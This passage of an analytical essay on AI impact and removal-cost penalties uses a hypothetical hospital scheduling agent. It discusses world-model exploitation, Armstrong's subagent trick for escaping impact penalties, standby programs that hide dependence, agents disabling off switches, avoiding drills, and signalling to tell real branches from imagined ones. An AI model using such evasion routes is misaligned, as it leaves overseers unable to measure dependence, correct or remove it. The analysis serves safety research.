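The formula is the best possible for a given δ, because the paper constructs two models that reach the limit exactly. Most models will do better than this worst case. In the paper's two examples of exploitable pairs, with an effective horizon of 10 steps, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the theorem allows up to 8.79 and 8.52. An agent that plans beyond the safe horizon loses the guarantee but does not necessarily have an exploit.

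Short planning horizons do seem to work in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) finds only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a simulated task in which an agent swings up a jointed arm. The paper suggests the differences are small because the agent looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step, after seeing where its last forecast went wrong. A hospital agent could correct its forecasts of ward demand in the same way, but it couldn't correct its forecast of what would follow its own removal if that removal never happened.

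### When the penalty comes from the same model

The exploitability results for world models assume a fixed reward function and allow errors only in the transition model. A removal-cost penalty doesn't meet this condition, because the penalty is part of the reward and is computed from the world model. For example, a hospital's agent may use the same model to predict next month's admissions and to estimate how the hospital would do without the agent, so both the transitions and the reward can be wrong at once.

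The results would apply directly if people set the penalty with a fixed formula that didn't use the agent's forecasts. For example, managers could deduct 0.4 points for every schedule that the planners didn't draw up themselves. The reward function would then be the same in the model and in reality. The winner's curse also applies directly, because it doesn't depend on where the errors come from.

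If the agent's model does supply the penalty, the designers first have to rewrite it as an ordinary reward, with a number for each state and action. They can do this for the weekly figures used so far. The state would have to include the planners' current skill. If the penalty covers only lost fallback, the state would also have to include the date, because the baseline changes over time. The main theorem then applies, because it holds for any two value functions, even if their rewards differ. If the agent can adjust its policy finely, there is an exploitable pair of policies unless the errors happen to keep the policies in the same order.

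The safe horizon needs more repair. Its proof uses a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, about how far the value of one policy can differ between two models. The exploitability paper sets the reward error in that result to zero. If ε_R is the largest error in the reward for one step and *h* is the effective horizon, the full bound is

largest difference in value = *h* − (1 − ε_R)*h* / (1 + (*h* − 1)δ).

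The faulty estimator gives 95 for planners who could actually handle 60. At a weight of 0.4, this makes the week's score wrong by 14 points, or about 0.11 of a range from 0 to 130. With δ still at 0.01 and a tolerance of one week's reward, the safe horizon falls from 11 weeks to about six and a half. If the agent predicted everything else perfectly, the horizon would still be only about nine weeks, and if the penalty were also correct, there would be no limit.

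The results apply to other versions of the penalty only by analogy. Suppose the removal cost covers everything that people would lose from now on, compared with keeping the agent. That cost depends on what the agent would do in later years, and so on the policy it is still choosing. A fixed number for each state can't represent this, and the proofs don't cover it. The proofs also assume that the agent can observe the state, but nobody can directly observe a planner's skill. The paper leaves partly observed and continuous worlds to future work.

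### The week the agent never sees

The safe horizon depends on the model's worst error over all states and actions, including those nobody has tried. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, point out that a dataset determines a model only for the states and actions it contains. A trained network still returns a figure for other states and actions, but only by extrapolating.

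Removing the agent is such a case. After a year, the hospital has records of 52 weeks with the agent and none without it. The closest evidence is the planners' performance before the agent arrived and on the few tasks they still do. Both probably make the planners look more capable than they would be if they had to take over everything tomorrow. An estimator with no programming faults could arrive at 95 from these records.

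The agent also influences what the hospital observes. It rejects the plan that leaves one day a week to the planners, so the hospital can't see how well they work alone. A yearly drill without the agent would reduce service somewhat and, by the agent's own estimate, achieve nothing, so the agent never schedules one. The planners' skills then decline, but the hospital gets no evidence of it.

The opposite mistake, in which the estimator overstates the value of practice, is less dangerous. The planners would work alone more often than necessary, but the hospital would have recent records of what they could do.

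An agent that wanted to hide the true figure might avoid drills as well. The managers can handle both cases by scheduling drills on a fixed calendar that the agent can't change. Real withdrawals of AI tools are another source of the missing data.

### Fireballs that never came

The best-known case of model exploitation comes from a video game. For *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 runs of random play in a game where the player dodges fireballs that monsters throw across a room. They trained a network to imitate the game, then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. The controller's score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

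In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some runs. When a fireball began to form, the controller could sometimes make it disappear by moving. Neither trick worked in the real game. The controller had access to the simulator's internal variables as well as the picture, which made weaknesses easier to find without altering the simulator's program.

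Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the simulator more random by raising a setting called the temperature. They report these average scores:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with nearly perfect simulated scores did slightly worse than chance. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so dodging made no difference to its score and it had nothing to learn from. Too much randomness also lowered the real score, because the simulated game became too hard to learn from. Ha and Schmidhuber had to test the controllers in the real game to find the best setting, and the equivalent test for the hospital would be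 to remove the agent.

### Repairing the model with human judgements

A newer method tries to correct the model itself without collecting more data from the real environment. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) propose showing people two imagined events and asking which is more realistic. Training then adjusts the model to give the chosen event the higher probability.

The wording of the question matters because someone asked which imagined run through a maze is *better* might choose one that passes through a wall, since it reaches the goal sooner. That choice would strengthen the error. Hospital managers might likewise favour the forecast that makes their new agent look safe.

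Asking about events at random is very inefficient. On small puzzles, a model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of one trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW therefore uses three versions of the model, and most of its questions are about situations where their predictions disagree.

In the main test, each version first learned from 500 recorded moves in a maze, and the method then had 1,600 comparisons to improve the versions. In 10-by-10 mazes, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the comparisons were random. In 20-by-20 mazes, it rose from 87.9 to 94.9 per cent, again compared with 93.2 per cent for random comparisons.

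In a separate test on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, 100,000 random comparisons made the model worse, while RENEW cut its error by about a third. Random comparisons did better than RENEW on two simple control tasks when the training allowed many updates.

A program made each comparison in these experiments by checking which imagined event was closer to the true one, and no people took part. The experiments measured how accurate and how uncertain the models were, but did not test whether an agent planning with a repaired model stopped exploiting it.

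The method suits errors that anyone can spot, such as an object passing through a wall. Each of RENEW's questions covered a single step, which here would be a week. Planners who lose 40 units of capacity over fifty weeks lose less than one unit a week, so no manager could tell a realistic week from an unrealistic one. The paper suggests longer sequences for slow changes, but to judge an imagined year, a manager would have to know how fast planners forget, which the hospital doesn't know.

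### Pessimistic estimates and their price

Designers usually defend against model exploitation with pessimism, lowering a plan's score in proportion to the uncertainty of the predictions about it. They often measure that uncertainty with an *ensemble*, a group of separately trained models, assuming that the models will disagree where their predictions are unreliable.

Suppose the ensemble estimates, on average, that the planners could handle 95 units under either plan. Its members' estimates have a standard deviation of 20 for planners who never practise, but only 2 for planners who work one day a week, because one ward already does this. The designers subtract one standard deviation from each average, giving 75 and 93. With this adjustment, doing all the scheduling scores 130 − 0.4 × 55 = 108, and leaving a day to the planners scores 120 − 0.4 × 27 = 109.2. The agent chooses the better plan,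 although the average estimate is as wrong as before.

This works because the uncertainty differs between the plans. For the 100 plans whose errors all had a standard deviation of 10, the deduction would be the same for every plan, so it would not change the agent's choice.

The ensemble's members must also disagree when they are wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyses what happens when they share errors. Suppose five models each have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.8. By the paper's formula, the average of the five still has errors with a standard deviation of about 9. The lowest of 100 such averages would understate the removal cost by about 23 units, compared with 25 for a single model and about 11 for five models with independent errors. The five correlated estimates for any one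 plan would typically differ from their average by only about 4 units, so the ensemble would look much more reliable than it was.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' own scores cannot reveal an error they all share without an outside measurement or a further assumption. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes this failure in ensembles that score the answers of language models. Far from their training data, all the members could go wrong in the same way. A week without the agent is far from the training data of every model that learned from the hospital's records, so all five might return 95. RENEW would also be prone to miss a shared error, since most of its questions concern cases where its models disagree.

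Pessimism also does harm when the original estimate was right. If the planners could handle 95 units without practice, the hospital should let the agent do all the scheduling. The pessimistic agent would instead leave the planners one day of scheduling a week, and patients would lose 10 units of service without any improvement in the fallback.

Ni and colleagues show a more extreme case with a choice between two slot machines. One pays out half the time, and the agent's data contain no plays on the other. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, the agent always plays the familiar machine, however good the other one is. Without the penalty, it tries the unfamiliar machine for a while and then settles on the better of the two, so it gives up a little reward when the unfamiliar machine is worse.

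Their full method, which also omits the penalty, performed about as well as the leading pessimistic methods across 33 benchmark datasets and set new records on seven. It simulates up to several hundred steps ahead, stopping early where the ensemble's uncertainty is high. It simulates this far despite the safe horizon because the alternative, a learned guess at all the later rewards, was even more prone to overestimation.

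The hospital's records contain few examples of the agent leaving work to the planners. If the designers apply the pessimistic deduction to the whole score, leaving work to the planners may look riskier than having the agent do everything. The deduction has to apply only to the estimate of how the hospital would manage without the agent.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) combines caution in the policy the agent actually follows with a plan to improve the model through real interaction. In the hospital, that interaction would be a day without the agent, which would give the estimator data and the planners practice.

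## Armstrong's subagent: handing dependence to another system

Running the hospital for a day without the agent shows how well the planners manage without it only if the planners take over. If the agent has installed a second scheduling program that starts when the agent stops, the managers will be measuring that program instead. The removal cost they find will be low and correct, so a more accurate world model or a better-protected estimator would not change it.

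Stuart Armstrong, who had proposed the low-impact penalty with Levinstein, worked out a case of this kind in 2020. He showed how an agent could escape a different impact penalty by building a *subagent*, another system that the agent starts and that then acts on its own.

### Attainable utility preservation

Armstrong's main target was *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), a penalty that Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*. It doesn't need a list of things to leave alone. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which it never has to pursue. Before each action, the agent works out how well it could achieve each extra goal afterwards if it tried, and it is penalized for any change. Breaking or seizing a machine changes how well the agent could do many other things.

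Let R_i be one of the extra goals and ∅ the action of doing nothing for one step. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward that the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best at that goal. The penalty is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s).

R is the reward for the real task and λ is the weight. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the penalty doesn't depend on the units the designer used for the goals.

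Because the formula takes absolute values, it penalizes the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so one that avoids shutdown ends up far more able than if it had done nothing and let people switch it off. If the formula penalized only losses, the agent could avoid shutdown without being penalized.

Turner and colleagues tested this in five small grid worlds, each with one tempting mistake, such as getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner or disabling the off switch. AUP used randomly generated extra goals and avoided all five mistakes, although the agent planned with a perfect model of each world. A variant that penalised only losses of ability disabled its off switch.

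### Three ways to imagine doing nothing

The AUP formula uses the *stepwise inaction baseline*, comparing the world after the agent's latest action with the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only that action. The older *whole-episode inaction baseline* is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. This is close to Armstrong and Levinstein's not-X.

The whole-episode baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In an example from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, an agent earns a point for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every moment it stays whole counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent therefore collects its point and puts the vase back on the belt. The stepwise baseline penalizes the rescue only once, so the agent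 has no reason to put the vase back.

A stepwise comparison misses delayed effects, though, as in the earlier off-switch example. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, then by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing. Designers therefore add *inaction rollouts*, which simulate what happens after the agent acts and after it does nothing, with the agent staying inactive from then on in both cases.

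Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a flaw in the rollouts too. Their agent has to open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the rollout, the agent gets the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it plans to close the door afterward. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

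The open-door problem also arises in the hospital. To start work, the agent has to move the planners to other duties. A good rollout penalizes it at once for the skill they will lose. From the next week on, the planners would lose that skill even if the agent did nothing, so the penalty gives it no reason to arrange refresher shifts. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the start of the episode, which penalizes leaving the door open but brings back the risk that the agent will undo its own good work.

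### A robot that builds a robot

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, puts a robot in a grid world with two buttons. The robot earns its reward the first time any robot steps on the blue button. The penalty uses a single extra goal, based on how soon the robot could get the red button pressed if that were its only goal.

The red button is eight moves away. If each turn of delay cuts a reward by a tenth, the robot's ability to achieve the red goal is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. A step towards the red button raises this to 0.48, so the robot's penalty under the stepwise baseline is 0.05 times the weight, compared with zero for standing still.

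The robot has three pieces beside it that it can assemble into a second robot without moving from its square. It puts together everything but the legs, programs the subagent to do nothing for two turns and then do as it likes, and attaches the legs last. At each step, the robot's quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, which takes the same number of moves as before. Because of the two idle turns, the finished subagent can't beat the robot to the button or get in its way. The robot's ability therefore stays at 0.43 throughout, and building the subagent incurs no penalty.

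From then on the robot stands still. The stepwise baseline compares the robot's action with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero on every later turn, whatever the subagent does. In a shorter post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong points out that this defeats every penalty with a plain stepwise baseline. Even a penalty based on a long list of outside quantities, like the list he and Levinstein proposed, would be zero.

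This applies directly to a hospital that penalizes its agent each week for any fallback lost compared with a week of inaction. The agent hands all the scheduling to a second program and stops working. Acting and pausing are now the same for the agent, so it gets no penalty while the fallback the planners provide falls from 100 units to 60.

### When the subagent can tell which branch it is in

Rollouts are the obvious repair to try, because running the world forward should show what the subagent does. To run them, the model has to assume how the first robot behaves during those imagined turns. Armstrong calls this assumed behaviour π₀ and gives the subagent a program with two cases. As long as the first robot follows π₀, the subagent keeps that robot's ability to reach the red button unchanged. If the first robot ever does anything else, the subagent is free of this constraint.

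Suppose π₀ has the robot walk back to base. The robot does so in every imagined branch, and the subagent behaves. In reality the robot stands still, so the subagent can tell that it is not in an imagined branch. The rollouts are accurate, because the subagent would do what they predict if the robot walked back.

The trick fails if π₀ is inaction, because the imagined robot and the real one both stand still, so the subagent can't tell the two cases apart and has to behave in both. The robot could still incur a tiny penalty to signal with a harmless movement. Without a signal, the comparison becomes a whole-episode baseline that starts when the robot builds the subagent.

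In the discussion under *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, one reader argued that rollouts would work if the designers chose the extra goals well. One of the goals could reward reaching any state except the one before the subagent existed. A working subagent would soon achieve it, so the agent would be penalized for building one. The reply was that this penalty isn't enough, because designers lower the penalty's weight until the agent does something useful, and building a subagent may then incur a smaller penalty than any safe way of being useful.

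### Where the penalty holds

With the whole-episode baseline, the robot can no longer get its penalty to zero just by standing still. The baseline is always a world in which the robot never moved, where its ability to reach the red button is 0.43. Armstrong treats gains and losses of ability separately.

If the penalty counts only gains, the robot must stay at least eight moves from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes too close, so the robot has to take a winding one of 28 moves, and the delay shrinks its reward from 1 to 0.05. If it instead spends five turns building a subagent, which can go down the short corridor in nine moves, the reward is 0.23. The subagent comes within one move of the red button, but the penalty depends on what the first robot could bring about, and that robot is still eight moves away.

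This works only if the robot gives up some control. If it could shout an order to press the red button and the subagent would obey, the robot's own ability would jump. The subagent also must not actually press the button. If it were about to, the first robot could achieve the red goal just by waiting, and the penalty would rise. The limit on what the robot *could* do has therefore become a limit on what the subagent *does*. In a companion post, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), the subagent gains the power to teleport anywhere, which the penalty was meant to keep from the first robot, and the penalty doesn't change.

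Losses of ability are different. Suppose the red button is now 15 moves away and the robot gives the only set of legs to its subagent. If the subagent ignores the button, the robot cannot get it pressed and is penalized for the lost ability. If the subagent presses it, the one-time reward is gone and the robot is penalized from then on. The robot avoids the penalty only if the subagent still takes its orders, and then the two together have kept the ability that the designers wanted to preserve.

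| What the penalty covers | Stepwise baseline | Whole-episode baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a list of outside quantities | Subagent escapes it | Penalty holds |
| The agent's loss of ability | Subagent escapes it | Penalty holds |
| The agent's gain of ability | Subagent escapes it | Subagent mostly escapes it |

The last two rows differ because an agent and its subagent can always do at least as much together as the agent can alone. Limiting the agent's loss of ability therefore limits the pair's loss too, but the pair can still gain more ability than the agent alone is allowed to. Unfortunately, the penalty on gains is what kept AUP from disabling its off switch.

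Armstrong's general diagnosis applies even without subagents. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so "the agent can evade it by adding restrictions to its own future actions". A robot that made itself unable to turn could walk past the red button without penalty, because it could no longer reach the button.

Armstrong worked all of this out on paper. He designed the worlds and wrote the subagent's programs himself, and he didn't train an agent to see whether it would find them. He concedes that a large set of extra goals would put many more constraints on a subagent, and says only that AUP's agent could "probably" build one.

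### The scheduling agent's standby

Removal cost is much easier to escape than AUP because the subagent only has to do the job when the agent is removed. It doesn't have to avoid a red button or work out which branch it is in.

Suppose the scheduling agent installs a standby program that takes over whenever the managers remove the agent. The hospital would then handle 128 units a week, so the removal cost is 130 − 128 = 2. If the managers removed both systems, the planners would be back at 60. The *joint removal cost*, what people lose if the whole group of systems goes at once, is still 70. At a weight of 0.4, the agent compares these plans:

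| Plan | Service with the agent | Service after removing the agent | Removal cost | Score | Service with neither system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all the scheduling | 130 | 60 | 70 | 102 | 60 |
| Leave one day a week to the planners | 120 | 95 | 25 | 110 | 95 |
| Do all the scheduling and install a standby | 130 | 128 | 2 | 129.2 | 60 |

The standby easily scores best, and the arithmetic is correct. An agent that applies today's estimator to the hospital's predicted state will also choose it, even though that agent refused to tamper with the estimator or falsify records. Penalizing the agent only for lost fallback makes no difference. The hospital would handle 100 if it had never deployed the agent and 128 after removing it, so it appears to have lost no fallback.

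The result is in the same direction as Armstrong's for gains in ability. People lose at least as much when two useful systems are removed as when only one is, so the figure for a single system can understate the figure for the pair but not overstate it.

A reader of Armstrong's post observed that AUP has this loophole because it doesn't distinguish between people and subagents. The hospital's estimator has the same loophole, since it would give the agent equal credit whether planners or another program did the work after the agent's removal.

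One possible fix is to count the agent and everything it built as one system, but Armstrong doubts that anyone can define a subagent in general. In his example, it could be a mindless boulder that the robot sets rolling past the red button, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder would do if it chose another path. At the hospital, the subagent might be a file of next year's schedules that the agent wrote in advance. Removing the agent would then do little harm until the file went out of date. A register of every program that the agent wrote, installed or configured would include the standby. It might not include the file, and it probably wouldn't include a program that the agent had talked the managers into buying.

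A better repair is to specify who does the work in the imagined world. The estimator would take what the hospital could have handled had the agent never come, and subtract what it could handle if people did all the scheduling with the tools they had before the agent came. The difference is 100 − 60 = 40, however many systems are standing by and whoever built them. At a weight of 2, the plan with the standby then scores 130 − 80 = 50, the same as doing all the scheduling without a standby. Leaving a day to the planners scores 110.

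The drawback is that the estimator must again predict the 60, which nobody has observed. A drill to measure it would have to switch off the standby too, and the patients would lose the full 70 units a week.

### Successors

Most agents will be replaced by a better system rather than a standby copy, but the removal cost behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose next year's model learns from the agent's records and corrections, and will handle 135 units a week. Once it is ready, the removal cost of the old agent is zero, because service goes up.

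The penalty therefore gives the agent an incentive to get its successor ready sooner. At a weight of 0.4, an agent that does all the scheduling loses 28 points a week until the successor is ready, and none afterwards. Designers might welcome an agent that doesn't resist replacement, but they might be less happy that it has an interest in how the next one is trained, particularly if a successor that shares its faults would reduce the penalty just as much.

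The estimates for both agents can also miss the lost fallback. The designers count nothing against the old agent, because its successor more than covers its work. To estimate the successor's lost fallback, they compare how the hospital would be doing if it had never deployed the successor with how it would do if the successor were removed. If the old agent would have retired by then in any case, both figures are 60, because the planners were already out of practice. The designers therefore count nothing against the successor either, and neither estimate includes the 40 units that the planners have lost.

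The designers can prevent this by measuring every model against the same baseline, a hospital that never deployed any scheduling AI. The successor would then start with a penalty of 40 for dependence it didn't cause. That may seem unfair, but the penalty is the only thing in the successor's objective that gives it a reason to get the planners back in practice.

A replacement is worth much more if people choose and test it without the agent's help. Once the agent is wrongly putting off patients, as in the earlier example, it is worth only 80 to the managers. A standby with the same fault is worth 78, so the managers keep the agent, and the estimate of 2 was no use to them. If they have bought a system from another supplier, and it handles 128 without the fault, they switch the same day. People usually remove an agent because they have stopped trusting it, which also gives them reason to distrust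 whatever it built or recommended.

But choosing the successor themselves doesn't restore the agent's incentive. With the other supplier's system on contract, the cost of removing the agent is close to zero under every plan. Doing all the scheduling scores about 130 and leaving a day to the planners scores 120, so the agent stops leaving them the day. The planners lose their skills even though nobody has gamed anything. Dependence can also spread this way across systems that nobody built to cover for one another.

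### Turner's reply

Turner replied to Armstrong within days. In his view the trouble came from the extra goals. An agent usually seeks power in order to achieve its *own* goal, and a clever one may find a way to do so that leaves its ability to achieve the extra goals untouched. He proposed using the agent's own task as the only extra goal:

penalty = λ × |Q_R(s, a) − Q_R(s, ∅)| / Q_R(s, ∅)

The penalty rises with the agent's ability to do its task, so a subagent built to hold the penalty down would also have to hold down the agent's success, and there would be no point in building it. Turner then refined the formula to ignore immediate reward and penalize only increases in that ability. In the grid world with the off switch, the refined agent resisted shutdown only when the penalty's weight was 0.125 or less, while a simple version of the original did so at any weight up to 1.

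Armstrong found a way round this too. Suppose the agent needs N turns to build the subagent. The subagent is programmed to hold the agent back for one turn before pursuing the task if the agent finishes on time, and to start on the task at once if the agent pauses and finishes a turn late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected success at every turn, so the agent incurs no penalty. Once the subagent exists, the agent can do nothing forever, as before. Turner largely accepted the point, but thought the problem was a flaw in how the formula measures inaction, which a better design might remove.

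Changing the goal does very little for removal cost, because removal cost is already measured in units of the agent's own task. The agent's goal is to serve patients, and the estimate of 2 is a loss of service. The handover works because the estimator removes only one system when people depend on two, which would be true whatever goal the designer measured.

Adding Turner's penalty could even do harm. Suppose the agent's goal includes the service that patients get after its removal, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the managers will remove it. With no fallback work, expected service is 0.9 × 130 + 0.1 × 60 = 123. A standby raises this to 129.8, so the agent would use resources to install one. But a course that brought the planners back to 95 would raise it to 126.5, so the agent would use resources for that too. If its goal ignores service after removal, it gains nothing from either.

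Victoria Krakovna's objection to Turner's version applies here too. She imagined an AI that designs viruses in a laboratory. If it let one escape, it might cause a pandemic without getting better at designing viruses, so a penalty on its own ability wouldn't register the disaster. Similarly, a scheduling agent doesn't get better at scheduling when the planners forget how to do it, so the penalty wouldn't register their loss of skill.

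### Replaceable by what?

An agent may have a legitimate reason to prepare a standby. Good engineers try to make their systems replaceable by writing documentation, using formats that other programs can read and keeping a backup ready. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also includes independent fallback systems among its remedies. If the managers can replace a faulty agent with a sound one the same afternoon, they have most of what they wanted from a removal-cost penalty.

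The objection is right about the agent, but what happens to the hospital depends on whether people could also do without the replacement. Instead of the standby, the replacement could be a simple rota program that applies written rules. The planners would stay in practice by working with these rules regularly, and could carry them out on paper. The hospital would then handle 125 units with the agent running, 105 with the rota program alone and 95 with neither. The removal cost would be 20, ten times as high as with the standby, but this hospital could turn everything off and still handle 95 units, while the other would handle 60.

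The managers should therefore see both figures. From the cost of removing the agent alone, they can judge whether they can get rid of that system, and a clean standby really does lower this cost. From what people could do with neither system, they can judge whether they can get rid of both, and the penalty should be based on this figure. A standby then doesn't change the agent's penalty, and the managers can ask for one whenever they think it useful.

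The planners can pass the test without matching the agent, but even 95 units may be more than the insurance is worth. A day of practice every week lowers service by 10 units while the systems run and raises it by 35 when both are off. If service were all that mattered, both systems would have to be off more than two weeks in nine for the practice to produce a net gain. The case for it has to rest on harm that the weekly figures leave out, such as a shared fault that the managers can't measure and so can't weigh against the loss of 70 units. The hospital could also lose less service by replacing the weekly day with a few full drills a year, if the planners' skills last from one drill to the next.

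## Two AIs aiming one laser: dependence that no single estimate records

People can come to depend on several systems together even if none of the systems built or installed another. Armstrong and Levinstein describe two AIs that each count as low-impact but together have an enormous impact. In their example, the designers intend this.

An asteroid is heading for Earth, and a correctly aimed laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would not supply the aim, because saving the planet is an enormous impact. The designers therefore split the job between two AIs, with Alice supplying the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate. Alice's score doesn't depend on how the world turns out if Bob is on. If Bob is off, she does best by giving the correct x-coordinate and otherwise leaving the world alone. She can do both, because the laser will miss without Bob's coordinate. Bob's score works the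 same way. In fact both AIs are almost certain to be on, so both coordinates are right and the laser hits the asteroid.

Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get one large effect that people have chosen while still ruling out other large effects. If Alice hid something dangerous in her coordinate, or escaped and took over the world, her impact would be large even with Bob off, which would lower her score.

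The same structure can hide dependence. Suppose the hospital runs two scheduling systems from different suppliers, and either can carry the whole load. It handles 130 units a week with both systems or with either one, and 60 with neither. If saving the Earth counts as 1, the losses are:

| Pair of systems | Loss from removing one while the other is off | Loss from removing one while the other is on | Loss from removing both |
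|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two interchangeable schedulers | 70 | 0 | 70 |

The usual removal-cost estimate assumes that the managers remove one system now and leave everything else running. It would show Alice's full importance but put each scheduler's at zero. Alice's own score assumes that the other system is off, so it would show the schedulers' importance but miss hers. Each method makes one assumption about whether the other system is running, and misses any dependence that appears only under the opposite assumption.

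### Objections to the split

Armstrong first described the scheme in the post *High impact from low impact*, where each AI assumes that something will scramble the other's signal. One reader objected that the first AI must assign some probability to the right y-coordinate arriving by another route. Its own correct coordinate might then save the planet, which would count as a large impact.

Another reader worried that an AI planning for a world that the asteroid was about to hit might buy more computing hardware with money from a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. If the AI recruited only people who wouldn't want their money back before the asteroid struck, the fraud would appear to do no lasting harm.

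A hospital's agent could make a similar mistake. If the hospital needs two systems and one agent assumes that the other has been off all year, it will also assume that the hospital's planners have worked every day and stayed in practice. It will then predict no loss of skill, even though the real planners are losing their skills.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Paper on reduced impact ideas* (2017), Vanessa Kosoy questioned whether the scheme was useful. With a formal model of the laser and the asteroid, designers could build a safe system that only solves the mathematical problem. Without one, the AI must work out the physics itself, and its "correct" coordinate might affect the world in a way nobody intended.

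The scheme also fails if the AIs can observe each other. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two robots that can each see that the other is active but must act as if it were not. The robots would have to invent complicated explanations for what they saw, and nobody could predict their behaviour. In *High impact from low impact continued*, Armstrong adds that the first AI could build a robot that gives the right coordinates if the second AI is off and does something else if it is on. The subagent in his later work uses the same trick to tell real branches from imagined ones. He tentatively proposes penalizing the first AI if a superintelligent reader of its output could work out that the second AI's state mattered.

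Scheduling systems in one hospital share wards and records all day, so designers can't rely on keeping them ignorant of one another.

### The warning and the patch

Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a series of low-impact AIs could produce the same effect by accident. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist and to what they produce. They call this a patch for one problem and say they can't prove that no others remain.

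Another of Armstrong's posts, *Utility vs Probability*, describes how to build such indifference. The designers multiply the AI's utility by zero in every world where a certain event happens, such as another AI being on. The AI then chooses as if the event were impossible, though it doesn't believe this. The designers also add a constant that makes the AI's expected utility the same whether or not the event happens, so the AI has no reason to cause or prevent it. The right constant depends on the AI's own probability estimates, so the designers can't set it from outside. The patch therefore relies on the module whose errors and possible tampering caused the earlier difficulties.

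If the designers applied the patch to the hospital's penalty, each system would calculate its removal cost as if the others were off. Each of the two interchangeable schedulers would then record the full 70, as the designers want. But if the hospital needed both systems, each would record zero, because neither is useful alone. The patch removes an AI's reason to plan around what other AIs will do, but their effects can still combine, as Alice's and Bob's do.

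### Ten systems, one loss

Suppose the hospital now has ten scheduling systems, and removing all ten would cost 70 units a week. If any one of them can carry the whole load, removing just one costs nothing, and the ten separate estimates add up to zero. If the hospital needs all ten, removing any one costs 70, and the estimates add up to 700.

As with the standby, the estimate of zero is correct, but it would mislead managers who found a fault in a model that all ten systems shared.

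Researchers who train teams of agents have a similar problem, known as credit assignment. The team earns a single score, and the designers must decide how much each agent contributed. A common answer is the *difference reward*, which *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines as

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_−i).

G(z) is the value of what the whole system did, and G(z_−i) is that value with agent i's contribution removed. The idea goes back at least to *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), which calls its version "wonderful life utility" because it resembles comparing the world with one where the agent had never existed.

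The rule is still in use. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train pairs of language models in which a Thinker writes reasoning and a Solver gives the final answer. The Thinker's credit is the pair's score minus the Solver's score on the same problem without help. With one training algorithm, across four base models, this raised accuracy on 500 maths problems by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points compared with giving both models the same reward. Results on other tests were mixed. Li and colleagues don't calculate the Solver's credit this way, because without the Solver there would be no final answer to score.

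A Thinker that adds nothing gets zero, which is correct here because the designers don't want to reward an agent for work its partner could do alone. An agent trained on difference rewards therefore gains by making itself necessary. A removal-cost penalty subtracts the same difference from the score, so an agent gains by being one of several that can do the same job.

Li and colleagues can also run the Solver alone as often as they like. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) points out that difference rewards need either the complete reward function or a simulator that the designers can reset, and a hospital has neither. It also warns that the default action, which replaces the agent's real one, can be hard to choose. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws it at random from the agent's own past actions. For a scheduling agent,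 those would mostly be competent schedules, so the comparison would show how good this week's schedule was but almost nothing about dependence.

### Dividing the loss

The *Shapley value*, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result among everyone who contributed to it. If the ten systems are removed one at a time, a system's Shapley value is the loss its removal causes, averaged over all possible orders. If the hospital can manage with any one of the ten, the first nine removals cause no loss and the last causes a loss of 70. Each system comes last in a tenth of the orders, so its value is 7. If the hospital needs all ten, the first removal causes the whole loss of 70 and the rest add nothing, so each value is again 7. Shapley values always add up to the joint removal cost, but the managers can't tell from them whether the hospital needs all ten systems or just one.

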